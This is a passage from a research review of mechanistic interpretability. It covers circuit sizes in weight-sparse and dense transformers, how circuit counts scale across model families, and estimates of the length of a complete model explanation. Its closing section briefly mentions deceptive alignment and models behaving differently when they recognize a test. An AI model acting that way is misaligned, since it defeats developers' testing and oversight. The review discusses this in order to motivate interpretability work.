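Gao and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. When they ablated the circuits from the full model, performance on the tasks collapsed. The nodes in the circuits must therefore matter to the full model, which would be unlikely if pruning had picked an arbitrary subset that happened to work.

But a node can be necessary and still have a different role in the pruned circuit than in the full model. In Drori's pronoun circuit, the nodes that carry the name's gender would probably pass a removal test, yet the circuit omits the attention pattern that the full model uses to find the name. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. This standard requires that ignored nodes can take any value they have on other text, and that two values with the same claimed meaning are interchangeable.

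Drori's experiments don't directly test OpenAI's circuits either. His models were smaller, and he replaced pruned nodes with zeros rather than their mean activations because zeros usually gave smaller circuits. With means, the pronoun task took about 100 nodes. He suggests in hindsight that those larger circuits may have been more faithful. One commenter, however, reported that mean ablation gave smaller circuits, so the effect may depend on the model.

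Normalization explains some of the small circuit sizes, just as it explains some self-repair. It amplifies whatever remains after pruning, so a few nodes can have as much effect on the logits as many nodes had before. When Drori held the normalization at the full model's values, circuits became much larger. They generalized better in one model and worse in another, so fixing the normalization does not solve the whole problem. Another commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, as the adversarial form of parameter decomposition does.

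Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and says the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The flaw also makes the factor of 16 uncertain, because the same kind of search produced both the sparse and the dense circuits, and it may find misleading shortcuts more easily in one kind of model than in the other.

### Single weights with a description

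Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by testing one weight at a time on ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. The weight passes if restoring it there undoes at least 75 percent of the damage and restoring it only on the other tokens undoes at most 25 percent. The rule may cover at most half of all tokens.

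On new text, 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from the OpenAI model reliably passed, as did 9.6 percent in Drori's sparse model. Only 1.5 percent passed in Drori's dense model and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed.

This is good evidence that sparse training changes the weights themselves, because it didn't involve searching for a task circuit. However, most nonzero weights failed. The rules can only refer to nearby tokens, so some of those weights may have a simple role that the rules can't express. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

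### Sparse activations and sparse factors

Another approach limits how many neurons are active, instead of how many weights are nonzero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 can be active at each token. They searched for the circuits behind 15 single predictions. In 14 cases, at most 50 neurons were enough to keep 95 percent of the right token's probability, and the median was 12.

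The count of 12 neurons alone does not show that sparse activations made the circuits smaller. The design limits the count by allowing at most 40 active neurons at any one token, and the count leaves out attention heads. Oskin found a median of 8 components in an ordinary model, using an easier test at a single position.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a dense model that already exists. They approximate each weight matrix as a product of two sparse matrices:

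original matrix ≈ sparse read matrix × sparse write matrix

Each unit between the two matrices reads from a limited set of dimensions and writes to another limited set. The algorithm chooses the nonzero entries so that the product of the two matrices gives nearly the same outputs as the original matrix on a sample of text.

One study replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, trained another model to be sparse from the start, and compared the two. Both had 26.77 million nonzero weights in their attention and MLP layers, about a third as many as the dense model.

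| Model | Tokens used | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Factored GPT-2 | 4.19 million | 3.90 |
| Factored GPT-2 after adjusting the nonzero values | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Model trained to be sparse | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

The adjusted model thus reached the same loss with less than 1 percent of the tokens, though it also benefited from GPT-2's original training. On Greater-Than and a pronoun task, the two models needed roughly similar numbers of edges. The factored model's circuits passed the removal test on all four tasks. On IOI and on completing documentation strings, however, removing the circuits from the model trained to be sparse had almost no effect or improved performance. This suggests that circuits from some sparse models may fail the removal tests that OpenAI's circuits passed. But Yan and colleagues' version was far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models, and they omitted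 the limit on active nodes.

When only one MLP matrix was replaced, the method also gave circuits with fewer edges than transcoders did, in models up to Qwen3.5-27B. These counts cover only the replaced matrix, so they don't measure the size of the circuit for the whole behavior.

### What the factor of 16 says about dense models

OpenAI's result shows that a model can do these simple tasks with far fewer connections than a dense model of equal pretraining loss appears to use. A large circuit in a dense model is therefore only weak evidence that the behavior is complicated. The result doesn't imply that the dense model contains an undiscovered circuit 16 times smaller.

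Some of the reduction in circuit size comes from counting edges rather than nodes. In a dense model, 20 neurons that each read from the same 20 dimensions have 400 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model reads from only two of those dimensions, there are 40 edges, a tenfold reduction with the same number of nodes.

The number of components also depends on the choice of axes. Gao and colleagues count individual dimensions of the residual stream, and a dense model can spread a single signal over most of them. Yan and colleagues found that two exact factorizations of a GPT-2 matrix into dense factors needed more edges than their sparse one for the same task performance, even though the computation was nearly the same. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP to imitate their sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. A simple computation could therefore look large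 in a dense model.

There is some evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. The long lists that caused errors in OpenAI's sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Sparse and dense models also do badly on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models with different mechanisms can make the same errors, and some tokens are hard for any model to predict. A stronger test would be to translate a whole sparse circuit across the bridges, ablate everything else in the dense model, and check whether it can still do the task. Gao and colleagues' bridge experiments changed only one node at a time.

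## Whether the count grows with the size of the model

Larger models have more components to spread a behavior over. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers in total, while Llama 3.1 8B has 1,056. If circuits grow in proportion, explanations of the largest models will be far longer than any published so far. Results from small models may carry over if circuits stay the same size.

Most measurements fall between these two cases. The number of components grows with model size, but more slowly, so the circuit makes up a smaller share of a larger model. The growth rate depends heavily on the unit counted, the search method and the task, and some studies find no growth.

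### Rising counts and falling shares in Pythia

The Pythia models suit this question because they share one design and one set of training data at many sizes. For each model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues ranked edges with integrated gradients, found the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the full model's performance, and counted its heads and MLP layers. The correlation between this count and model size was 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, 0.9 for Greater-Than, and 0.6 for choosing a pronoun that matches a name.

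This is weak evidence of growth. Pythia has only six models in that range, and with so few points a correlation below about 0.81 could easily be due to chance. Only Greater-Than has a correlation above that. A correlation also doesn't show how fast the count grows, because a count that doubles and one that rises twentyfold can both have a correlation of 0.9. Tigges and colleagues averaged the counts over all the saved stages of training, including early ones when the models could not yet do the tasks. Their search also covered circuits of up to 5 percent of a model's edges, so it could return larger circuits in larger models.

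Makou and colleagues give exact edge counts for the circuits that copy a word from an earlier sequence. The share of edges their search kept fell from 29–32 percent in the model with 70 million parameters to 2.5–3.2 percent in the one with 1.4 billion. The range at each size reflects how common the words were. The table gives the averages, with two columns calculated from the published figures.

| Pythia model | Heads and MLP layers in the model | Possible edges | Edges in the circuit | Share of possible edges | Circuit edges per head or MLP layer |
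|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 54 | 1,324 | 409 | 30.9 percent | 7.6 |
| 160M | 156 | 11,467 | 1,407 | 12.3 percent | 9.0 |
| 410M | 408 | 80,581 | 3,581 | 4.4 percent | 8.8 |
| 1B | 144 | 10,009 | 915 | 9.1 percent | 6.4 |
| 1.4B | 408 | 80,581 | 2,277 | 2.8 percent | 5.6 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of edges grows from 409 to 2,277, a factor of 5.6. The number of possible edges grows faster, from 1,324 to 80,581, a factor of 61, so the share falls from 30.9 percent to 2.8 percent.

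The circuit's share of the edges falls mostly because the number of possible edges grows faster than the number of components. Doubling the components roughly quadruples the possible edges, because nearly every component connects to every later one. In all five models, the circuit has between 5.6 and 9.0 edges for each head or MLP layer in the model, so it grows only about as fast as the number of components. The share of heads in the circuit falls less steeply, from 85 percent (about 41 of 48) at 70 million parameters to 44 percent (about 170 of 384) at 1.4 billion, while the number of heads in it quadruples.

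The number of parameters predicts these counts poorly. The model with 1 billion parameters has a smaller circuit than the one with 160 million, because it has only 8 heads in each of its 16 layers. Across model families, GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 2,235,025 possible edges, while the larger Llama 3 8B has 1,592,881.

The 410M and 1.4B models have identical graphs and differ only in the length of their vectors. The larger model's circuit has 36 percent fewer edges, but that difference is too small to be good evidence that wider models need fewer connections. Makou and colleagues chose a separate pruning threshold for each model, and moving to the next threshold up or down changes the size of a circuit two- to threefold. The larger model's circuit also keeps only 90 percent of the full model's accuracy, compared with 97.5 percent for the smaller model's.

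Even the 5.6-fold growth is smaller than the change that training alone can produce. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, the adversarially trained GPT-2 small needed an eighth as many edges as the standard one to reach 95 percent faithfulness on IOI, and a quarter as many on Greater-Than (2,000 against 8,000). A study comparing a standard model with a larger, adversarially trained one could therefore find that circuits shrink with size.

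### Searches that get worse in larger models

The size of a measured circuit is only an upper bound on the number of components needed, and the bound may become looser as models grow. Makou and colleagues repeated their copying experiment with integrated gradients instead of ACDC. For the larger models, the new circuits needed three to five times as many edges as the ACDC circuits just to reach half of the full model's accuracy. At 1.4 billion parameters, they needed about 11,400 edges instead of 2,277. A researcher who used only integrated gradients would have found much faster growth with model size.

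The same problem appears in circuits for single prompts. In Llama 3 8B, Wu and Barez's search found circuits of 5,000 edges that scored 0.4 on average, while the standard ranking scored lower even with 300,000 edges. The standard ranking therefore overestimated the circuit size by a factor of at least 60, compared with 40 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

Circuits of 5,000 edges scored about 0.6 in the smaller model, which suggests that the larger one needs more edges for the same score. However, the tests on the 8B model used different prompts, which were astronomy questions and multiplication problems. Also, 5,000 edges are 1.3 percent of the smaller model's graph but only 0.3 percent of the larger one's.

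### Twelve models from 124 million to 7 billion parameters

Oskin applied the methods he had used on his own GPT-2-sized model to twelve models trained by other organizations, again counting neurons and attention dimensions. Three of his measurements are relevant to whether the count grows with model size. One is the signed count, which was 53 components for his own model. Another is the size of the smallest set found that produces the predicted token, which was 8 components for that model.

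For the third measurement, Oskin traces a prediction back through the model. The trace starts with the components in the signed count, adds the components that supply most of their input, and repeats this step for each newly added component until no new ones appear, which took seven to ten rounds. Ablating the resulting upstream set changed 97 to 100 percent of predictions, while ablating a random set of the same size changed 1 to 7 percent.

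| Model | Signed count | Smallest set found | Successful searches for that set | Upstream set | Upstream share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 81 | 6 | 131 of 150 | 984 | 2.1 percent |
| OPT, 125M | 31 | 16 | 141 of 150 | 700 | 1.5 percent |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 60 | 3 | 97 of 150 | 3,822 | 3.4 percent |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 71 | 4 | 71 of 150 | 2,406 | 1.7 percent |
| Gemma-3, 1B | 208 | 2 | 134 of 150 | 3,224 | 1.6 percent |
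| OLMo-2, 1B | 76 | 2 | 100 of 150 | 3,483 | 2.1 percent |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 101 | 6 | 60 of 150 | 1,831 | 1.1 percent |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 136 | 2 | 121 of 150 | 4,540 | 2.7 percent |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 132 | 3 | 65 of 150 | 4,076 | 1.4 percent |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 162 | 4 | 102 of 150 | 3,726 | 1.2 percent |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 191 | 2 | 32 of 60 | 8,602 | 1.4 percent |
| Mistral, 7B | 330 | 2 | 47 of 60 | 11,114 | 1.9 percent |

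Whether the count grows with model size depends on which of the three measurements is used. The signed count tends to rise, although it ranges from 76 to 208 among models with about 1 billion parameters. The upstream set stays at 1 to 3 percent of the model, so its size grows roughly in proportion to the number of components. The smallest sufficient set doesn't grow, and it has only two components in each of the two largest models.

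The three Qwen2.5 models are the best to compare because they belong to one family. From 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the number of components grows by a factor of 4.6, the upstream set by 3.6 and the signed count by 2.7, while the sufficient set shrinks from four components to two. The number of top-ranked components whose removal changes the prediction stays about the same, at 8, 12 and 9.

Two components in a large model can still have more weights than four in a small one. A neuron in the 7B model has four times as many weights as one in the 0.5B model, because the vectors it reads and writes are four times as long. If all the components are neurons, the four in the 0.5B model have about 10,800 weights in total, and the two in the 7B model have about 21,500.

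The smallest sets are also less certain in the larger models, because the medians cover only successful searches. For Qwen2.5 7B, the search failed on 28 of 60 predictions. If those 28 need larger sets than the other 32, the median over all 60 is close to the size of the largest set found rather than to 2. For Llama-3.2 1B, more than half the searches failed, so the median over all predictions cannot be determined.

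Oskin describes finding circuits in very large models as an unsolved search problem. His search usually takes a few dozen runs of a 12-layer model. In a 24-layer model, it succeeds for most predictions, but for the rest it uses up a budget ten times as large without finding a minimal set.

The test may also be easier for some larger models. In Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, keeping the two components with the largest direct contributions produced the right token in about a fifth of cases. In GPT-2, keeping the top six produced it in 1 percent of cases. The test leaves all other token positions intact, so a larger model could appear to need fewer components if it does more of the computation at earlier positions.

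The upstream share, too, is small only in the unit Oskin uses. If a head counts when any of its dimensions is in the upstream set, the set includes at least half of the heads in every model, and 103 of 104 in Gemma-3 1B.

### One head in Qwen, many in Pythia

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the type of attention matters more than the size of the model. In standard attention, every head computes its own query, key and value. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key and one value, which saves memory. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80 percent of its performance.

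The three tasks were IOI, repeating a pattern of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For factual recall, he tested each model both on the facts that every model in its family could recall and on all the facts that it could recall itself.

| Model | IOI | Repeated tokens | Facts known to the whole family | Facts known to this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
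| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The families clearly differ, and neither shows steady growth on all the tasks. But these numbers count the heads whose removal breaks the task, not how many heads produce the answer, so Qwen's circuits could be as large as Pythia's but have less backup.

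The unit of counting also differs between the families. Venkatesh notes that ablating a shared value affects every head that uses it, six or seven at once in these Qwen models. In each model, the five highest-scoring heads for IOI all share one value. Breaking IOI may therefore take six or seven heads in Qwen, compared with two to five in Pythia. This correction removes the difference on IOI but not on factual recall.

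In each of the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both IOI and factual recall belong to the same group in the first layer. This suggests that the group does something more general than finding names or recalling capitals, as the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small does. Venkatesh showed that ablating a random head in a middle layer does no damage, but ablating the first-layer group and measuring the loss on ordinary text would be a better control. This concern applies less to the smallest Qwen model, because its most important group for IOI is in the last layer.

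Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that only matched models could isolate the effect of attention. The prompts also differed, because Qwen received the facts as questions and Pythia received them as sentences to complete. He also reports a sudden change in Qwen's factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but his evidence is inconsistent. He writes that breaking recall in the smallest model takes eight ablations, while his table lists one.

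Some of the Pythia results are weak too. On IOI, the right name's logit is only 0.29 to 0.55 higher than the wrong name's, which means odds of less than 2 to 1, so there is little performance to lose. The 135 heads counted for factual recall are nearly all of the 144 in Pythia-160M, which suggests that recall in this model does not depend on a particular set of heads.

Grouped-query attention doesn't always concentrate a behavior in a few heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how models label a new item after reading labeled examples. In a Qwen model with grouped-query attention, a circuit of 189 heads did better than the full model. Removing any single head lowered the correct label's lead by at most 0.14 logits. The paper ablated heads only at the final query, so the count leaves out computation at the labeled examples.

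### Three counts for copying

Copying a repeated sequence has been measured at more model sizes than any other behavior, and the count depends heavily on the method. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. He selected heads that attend to the right position at least 50 times as much as to others, then ablated them as a group. The models ranged from 51 million parameters to OLMoE, which has 7 billion but uses only about 1 billion for each token. In every model, three to six heads were necessary.

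Copying may depend on more than those heads, because the method detects only one attention pattern. The number of heads also depends on the cutoff: in Pythia 1B, 3 heads pass at 50 times, 6 at 30 times and 11 at 10 times. The larger models also did the task poorly to begin with. Pythia 1B predicted the right token only 4 percent of the time, and OLMo 1B only 1 percent.

Xu also counted all the heads whose attention to the right position was above chance. They made up 18.1 percent of the heads in Pythia 160M, 18.5 percent in Pythia 410M and 25.8 percent in Pythia 1B, or about 26, 71 and 33 heads. Like the edge counts, this count follows the number of heads in the model more closely than the number of parameters.

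For Pythia models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters, the number of heads involved in copying is 3 to 11 by Xu's method, 22 by Venkatesh's and about 170 by Makou and colleagues'. Differences in the prompts explain part of the gap. Makou and colleagues repeat five words before the model continues the sequence, and Pythia-160M then gets at least 92.9 percent right, while Venkatesh repeats a single token and finds no measurable copying ability in the same model. These differences between studies are larger than most differences between model sizes within a study, so a curve combining counts from several papers would not reliably show how the count grows with model size.

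### Above 10 billion parameters

Researchers had already applied circuit methods to much larger models by 2023. Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. According to Venkatesh, the standard techniques still worked, but the team only partly understood what the components it found did. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues introduced edge pruning, which learns a mask over a model's edges. According to Makou and colleagues, edge pruning found circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many edges as those from earlier methods at equal faithfulness, and also ran on CodeLlama 13B. Both studies show that the search is possible at this scale, but neither varied model size while holding everything else fixed.

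More recent counts are scarce and hard to trust. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report circuits for modular arithmetic with 49 nodes in GPT-2 small and 347 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These sizes are not comparable, because the circuits omit attention heads and the share of the model's accuracy they keep falls from 97 to 82 percent as the models grow. They also report an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small that took four hours, but with thousands of features to choose from, there are far too many possible circuits to search in that time.

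*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compares model sizes more soundly. It studies Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process both images and text, at 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. It searches for the relevant heads from scratch in every model and tests them on new pairs of prompts from that model. It aims to check whether the same mechanism appears at each size, not to count the heads involved.

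### Tasks that small models can already do

Researchers comparing models of different sizes need a task that every model can do, and such tasks are usually easy. On the four tasks that Tigges and colleagues used, all the Pythia models except the smallest perform about the same by the end of training. On the copying task, models with 160 million parameters or more have accuracy above 92 percent. Weight-sparse models have smaller circuits when researchers make them wider, but this result also comes from tasks that small models can do.

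If Pythia-160M can do IOI with 156 attention heads and MLP layers in total, the task doesn't require more than that. A larger circuit in a larger model must have another cause, such as more backup components, a finer division of the same work or a worse search for the circuit. Measurements on tasks that small models can do therefore can't show how many components an ability requires if only large models have it.

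Harder tasks bring a different problem, because the models no longer perform equally well. On a Qwen3-VL task that involves planning ahead in a list, the model with 2 billion parameters (2B) gets both prompts of a pair right 48 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent for the 4B model and 100 percent for the 32B model. A smaller circuit in the 2B model might therefore be an incomplete version of the mechanism.

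Keeping only the prompts that each model answers correctly doesn't solve this, because larger models are then tested on a broader set. In Venkatesh's factual recall tests, Pythia-1.4B recalled 265 facts and Pythia-6.9B recalled 357. When each model was tested on the facts it had recalled, the number of heads needed to break recall fell from 36 in the smaller model to 4 in the larger. The trend reversed on the 84 facts that every model in the family recalled, where the number rose from 50 to 93.

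A fair comparison would use the same prompts for every model, check that the models answer them with similar confidence, and add components until each circuit reaches the same faithfulness. It would also need to search more thoroughly in the larger models, until more searching no longer made their circuits smaller. The result would still apply only to tasks that the smallest model can do. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that more complex tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, would show different trends.

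## What measured sizes imply for explaining a whole model

Nobody has explained every behavior of a language model, so any estimate of how long a full explanation would be has to extrapolate from the few behaviors that researchers have measured. The extrapolation needs four premises:

1. Each behavior uses a certain number of components on average.
2. The model has a certain number of behaviors.
3. Each component serves a certain number of behaviors on average.
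4. Explaining one component takes a certain number of bits on average.

They combine as follows:

components to explain = behaviors × components per behavior / behaviors per component

length of explanation = components to explain × bits per component

The number of components to explain can't exceed the number in the model. If the first formula gives more than that, the behaviors must share more components than assumed in the third premise.

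### A low case and a high case

The table applies this to the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, excluding the attention heads. The last column shows how much longer the explanation becomes if only that premise changes from its low value to its high value.

| Premise | Low case | High case | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per behavior | 200 | 3,200 | 16 times |
| Behaviors | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 23 times |
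| Behaviors per neuron | 10 | 2 | 5 times |
| Bits per neuron | 480 | 196,608 | 410 times |

The two sizes per behavior come from subject–verb agreement and from one arithmetic operator. The number of behaviors and the number of behaviors per neuron are guesses. Nobody has counted a model's behaviors, and it isn't clear whether two versions of IOI are one behavior or two. A sentence of 60 characters takes 480 bits, and all 12,288 of a neuron's weights take 196,608 bits.

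In the low case, describing 20,000 neurons takes 9.6 million bits, or 1.2 megabytes, about as much text as a long novel. In the high case, the formula gives 1.6 billion neurons, so the limit of 458,752 applies. The explanation is then the full set of MLP weights, which takes 90 billion bits.

The total length depends most on how much explanation each neuron needs. Because the model has a limited number of neurons, the other three premises together can lengthen the low-case explanation by a factor of at most 23. They would matter as much as the explanation per neuron only if the low case covered every behavior with about 1,100 neurons. The measured circuit for a single arithmetic operator has almost three times that many.

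All of this concerns one predicted token at a time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues) points out that current models increasingly depend on sampled text, long conversations and outside tools, which makes their algorithms much more complex. An explanation of such behavior would also have to cover how one step affects the next, and the four premises don't account for that.

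### How much behaviors share

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for evidence against the worst case, in which a model handles each task in a different way.

"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" compared IOI with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium. A Colored Objects prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the color of the pencil. Each task's circuit consisted of the 2 percent of heads that mattered most at each stage of the computation. The two circuits together had 32 heads, and 25 of them were in both. The other seven were three inhibition heads and a negative mover head used only for IOI, and three heads used only for Colored Objects, which pass information to the mover heads about which object the question refers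 to. Someone who already understands the IOI circuit therefore has only 3 more heads to learn for Colored Objects, instead of 28.

The interactions between heads also carried over. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6 percent of the Colored Objects prompts correctly. Its inhibition heads were active on this task, but they acted against all the listed colors, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit.

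Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks they expected to need similar processes, and they counted only attention heads. They note that the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small has essentially no overlap with the IOI circuit.

Newer studies also find that reuse depends on how similar the tasks are. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. Similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. On average, 73 percent of a task's heads were the same across two styles of prompt.

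*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a study of how to edit facts in a model, compared all 19,900 pairs of 200 circuits from GPT-2 Large. The circuits overlapped substantially more than random sets of the same sizes. This is a weak test, because circuits that share only a few general-purpose components would also pass it.

Measured reuse depends heavily on the unit counted. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selected the top 10 percent of components for each prompt, then looked for those selected on at least half of a task's prompts. These common components made up a median of 88.6 percent of a single prompt's circuit when the units were heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9 percent when they were neurons. A whole MLP layer is reused often, but it contains thousands of neurons and takes far more than a sentence to explain. An estimate of the work needed to explain a whole model therefore can't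 combine the high reuse of layers with the short explanations of neurons.

The search method also affects how much reuse a study finds. The circuits of heads and MLP layers that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56 percent of the components that appeared in either one. The circuits that integrated gradients and RelP found for the same task shared only 23 percent. Some of the apparent reuse between tasks may therefore reflect which components a method tends to select.

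### One component with several jobs

Reuse shortens an explanation only if the component does the same thing each time. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a head's role may change between tasks. The head may respond to different facts, or its output may affect later components differently. If each neuron in the low case served its ten behaviors in ten different ways, describing it would take ten sentences instead of one. The explanation would grow from 9.6 million to 96 million bits, the same length as with no reuse.

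Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B are the most encouraging evidence that a whole model can be explained. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. He also warns that these shares depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

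If the same shares held for the 917,504 poles of Llama 3.1 8B, one sentence per job would take about 458 million bits, or 57 megabytes. About 27,500 poles, or 3%, would remain unexplained. If the only way to describe them were to copy their weights, that could take up to 5.4 billion bits, almost twelve times as many as all the sentences.

Reactions to Cammarata's essay show that researchers disagree widely. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings.

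The 90 percent and 0.01 percent figures are so far apart partly because they measure different things. Someone can name a neuron's main job by looking at the text that activates it. Explaining how the neuron works also requires knowing how earlier components produce that activation, how strong it is, and what later components do with it. The disagreement is therefore largely about the fourth premise, which also affects the total most.

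### What learned features leave out

Researchers can also replace a model's activations with a learned dictionary's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original computation. Circuits of features need autoencoders at many layers, which could reduce performance further.

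He argued that the usual way of reporting loss hides this damage. Reducing loss from 2.0 to 1.5 takes much more training than reducing it from 5.0 to 4.5, so the same increase in loss undoes more training in a better model. In a reply, the researcher Leo Gao agreed and criticized a common score called loss recovered, which compares the damage with the damage from zeroing the activations.

The percentage of loss recovered can be misleading, as it is for the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which is equivalent to losing most of its training computation. If zeroing everything had raised the loss to 10, the loss recovered would still be (10 − 2.94) / (10 − 2.71), or 97 percent. Converting loss into training computation is also uncertain because, as Neel Nanda said in reply to Bushnaq, it is hard to find the right curve for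 a given model.

At the end of 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that feature dictionaries still had a significant approximation error that "shows no signs of going away". They didn't know how small the error would have to be, or what researchers could do if it were smaller.

Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the model, but a short list of them is still incomplete. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire removed the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP blocks for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Keeping 8 percent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would still leave about 36,700 per token.

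A 2.9 percent increase in loss also adds up when the explanation has to cover a lot of text. If the original loss is 2.0 nats per token, the increase is 0.058 nats, or 0.084 bits, per token. Over a trillion tokens, that is 84 billion bits, almost as many as the MLP weights in the high case.

### Stored facts as a lower limit

Some of what a model contains can't be described briefly. Suppose a model has memorized a million unrelated facts, and each has 1,024 equally likely answers. There are 2^10,000,000 possible sets of answers, so a description needs about 10 million bits to distinguish one set from the others. No explanation that includes the facts can be much shorter.

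Controlled experiments have estimated how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found a capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which can only be memorized, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

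For a model with 8 billion parameters, these estimates give a capacity of 16 to 29 billion bits. The weights take 128 billion bits at 16 bits each, so a model filled with facts might have a description between an eighth and a quarter as long as its weights. A model trained on ordinary text may store less than its capacity, and the minimum length of its description depends on what it has stored.

Even if Llama 3.1 8B used only a tenth of the smaller capacity, its facts would take 1.6 billion bits, about 170 times the length of the whole explanation in the low case. The low case is therefore plausible only if the explanation leaves out the facts.

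Leaving them out may be reasonable if the reader can look them up. Suppose the model answers 90 percent of the million questions correctly and the reader has a reference book with all the right answers. The explanation then has to state which 100,000 answers are wrong, which takes about 470,000 bits, and what the model answers instead, which takes another million. The total is about 1.5 million bits instead of 10 million.

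The limit also doesn't apply to the procedures that use the facts. A program that searches a telephone directory can be a few lines long, however many numbers the directory contains. A model could likewise have one short procedure for recalling any country's capital. The evidence on whether models' procedures are short is mixed, since much of IOI fits a three-step procedure but arithmetic seems to need thousands of neurons with narrow rules. A neural network also doesn't have to store its facts and procedures in separate components, so researchers may be unable to explain one without the other.

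### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

The case for complete reverse engineering is that testing can miss harmful behavior. Researchers can test a model on only a small share of possible inputs, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Barez and colleagues warn that current safety training and adversarial testing don't reliably handle deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. A list of a model's mechanisms could rule out particular harmful behaviors, but only if it is nearly complete, because the harmful mechanism could be in the few percent left unexplained.

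Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that explaining a whole model is probably out of reach. They compare a model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce the behavior of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to an explanation of less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably be much simpler and more efficient.

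A kilobyte is a very strict target because it has room for only about 800 of the ten-bit facts in the example above. The facts stored in any useful model would not fit, even without the rest of the description. But people often work with much longer descriptions. Programmers maintain software with millions of lines of code and read only the part they need. A short description also doesn't mean that a system takes little computation to run. OpenAI's weight-sparse models, for example, have small circuits but need far more computation than ordinary models.

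Hendrycks and Hiscott's point that risks often arise in edge cases is harder to answer, because compression removes rare exceptions first. The measurements support this concern. The last few percent of faithfulness can require most of the components, and a component that matters on few prompts gets a low average score. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, which they have used to make models more honest and harder to attack.

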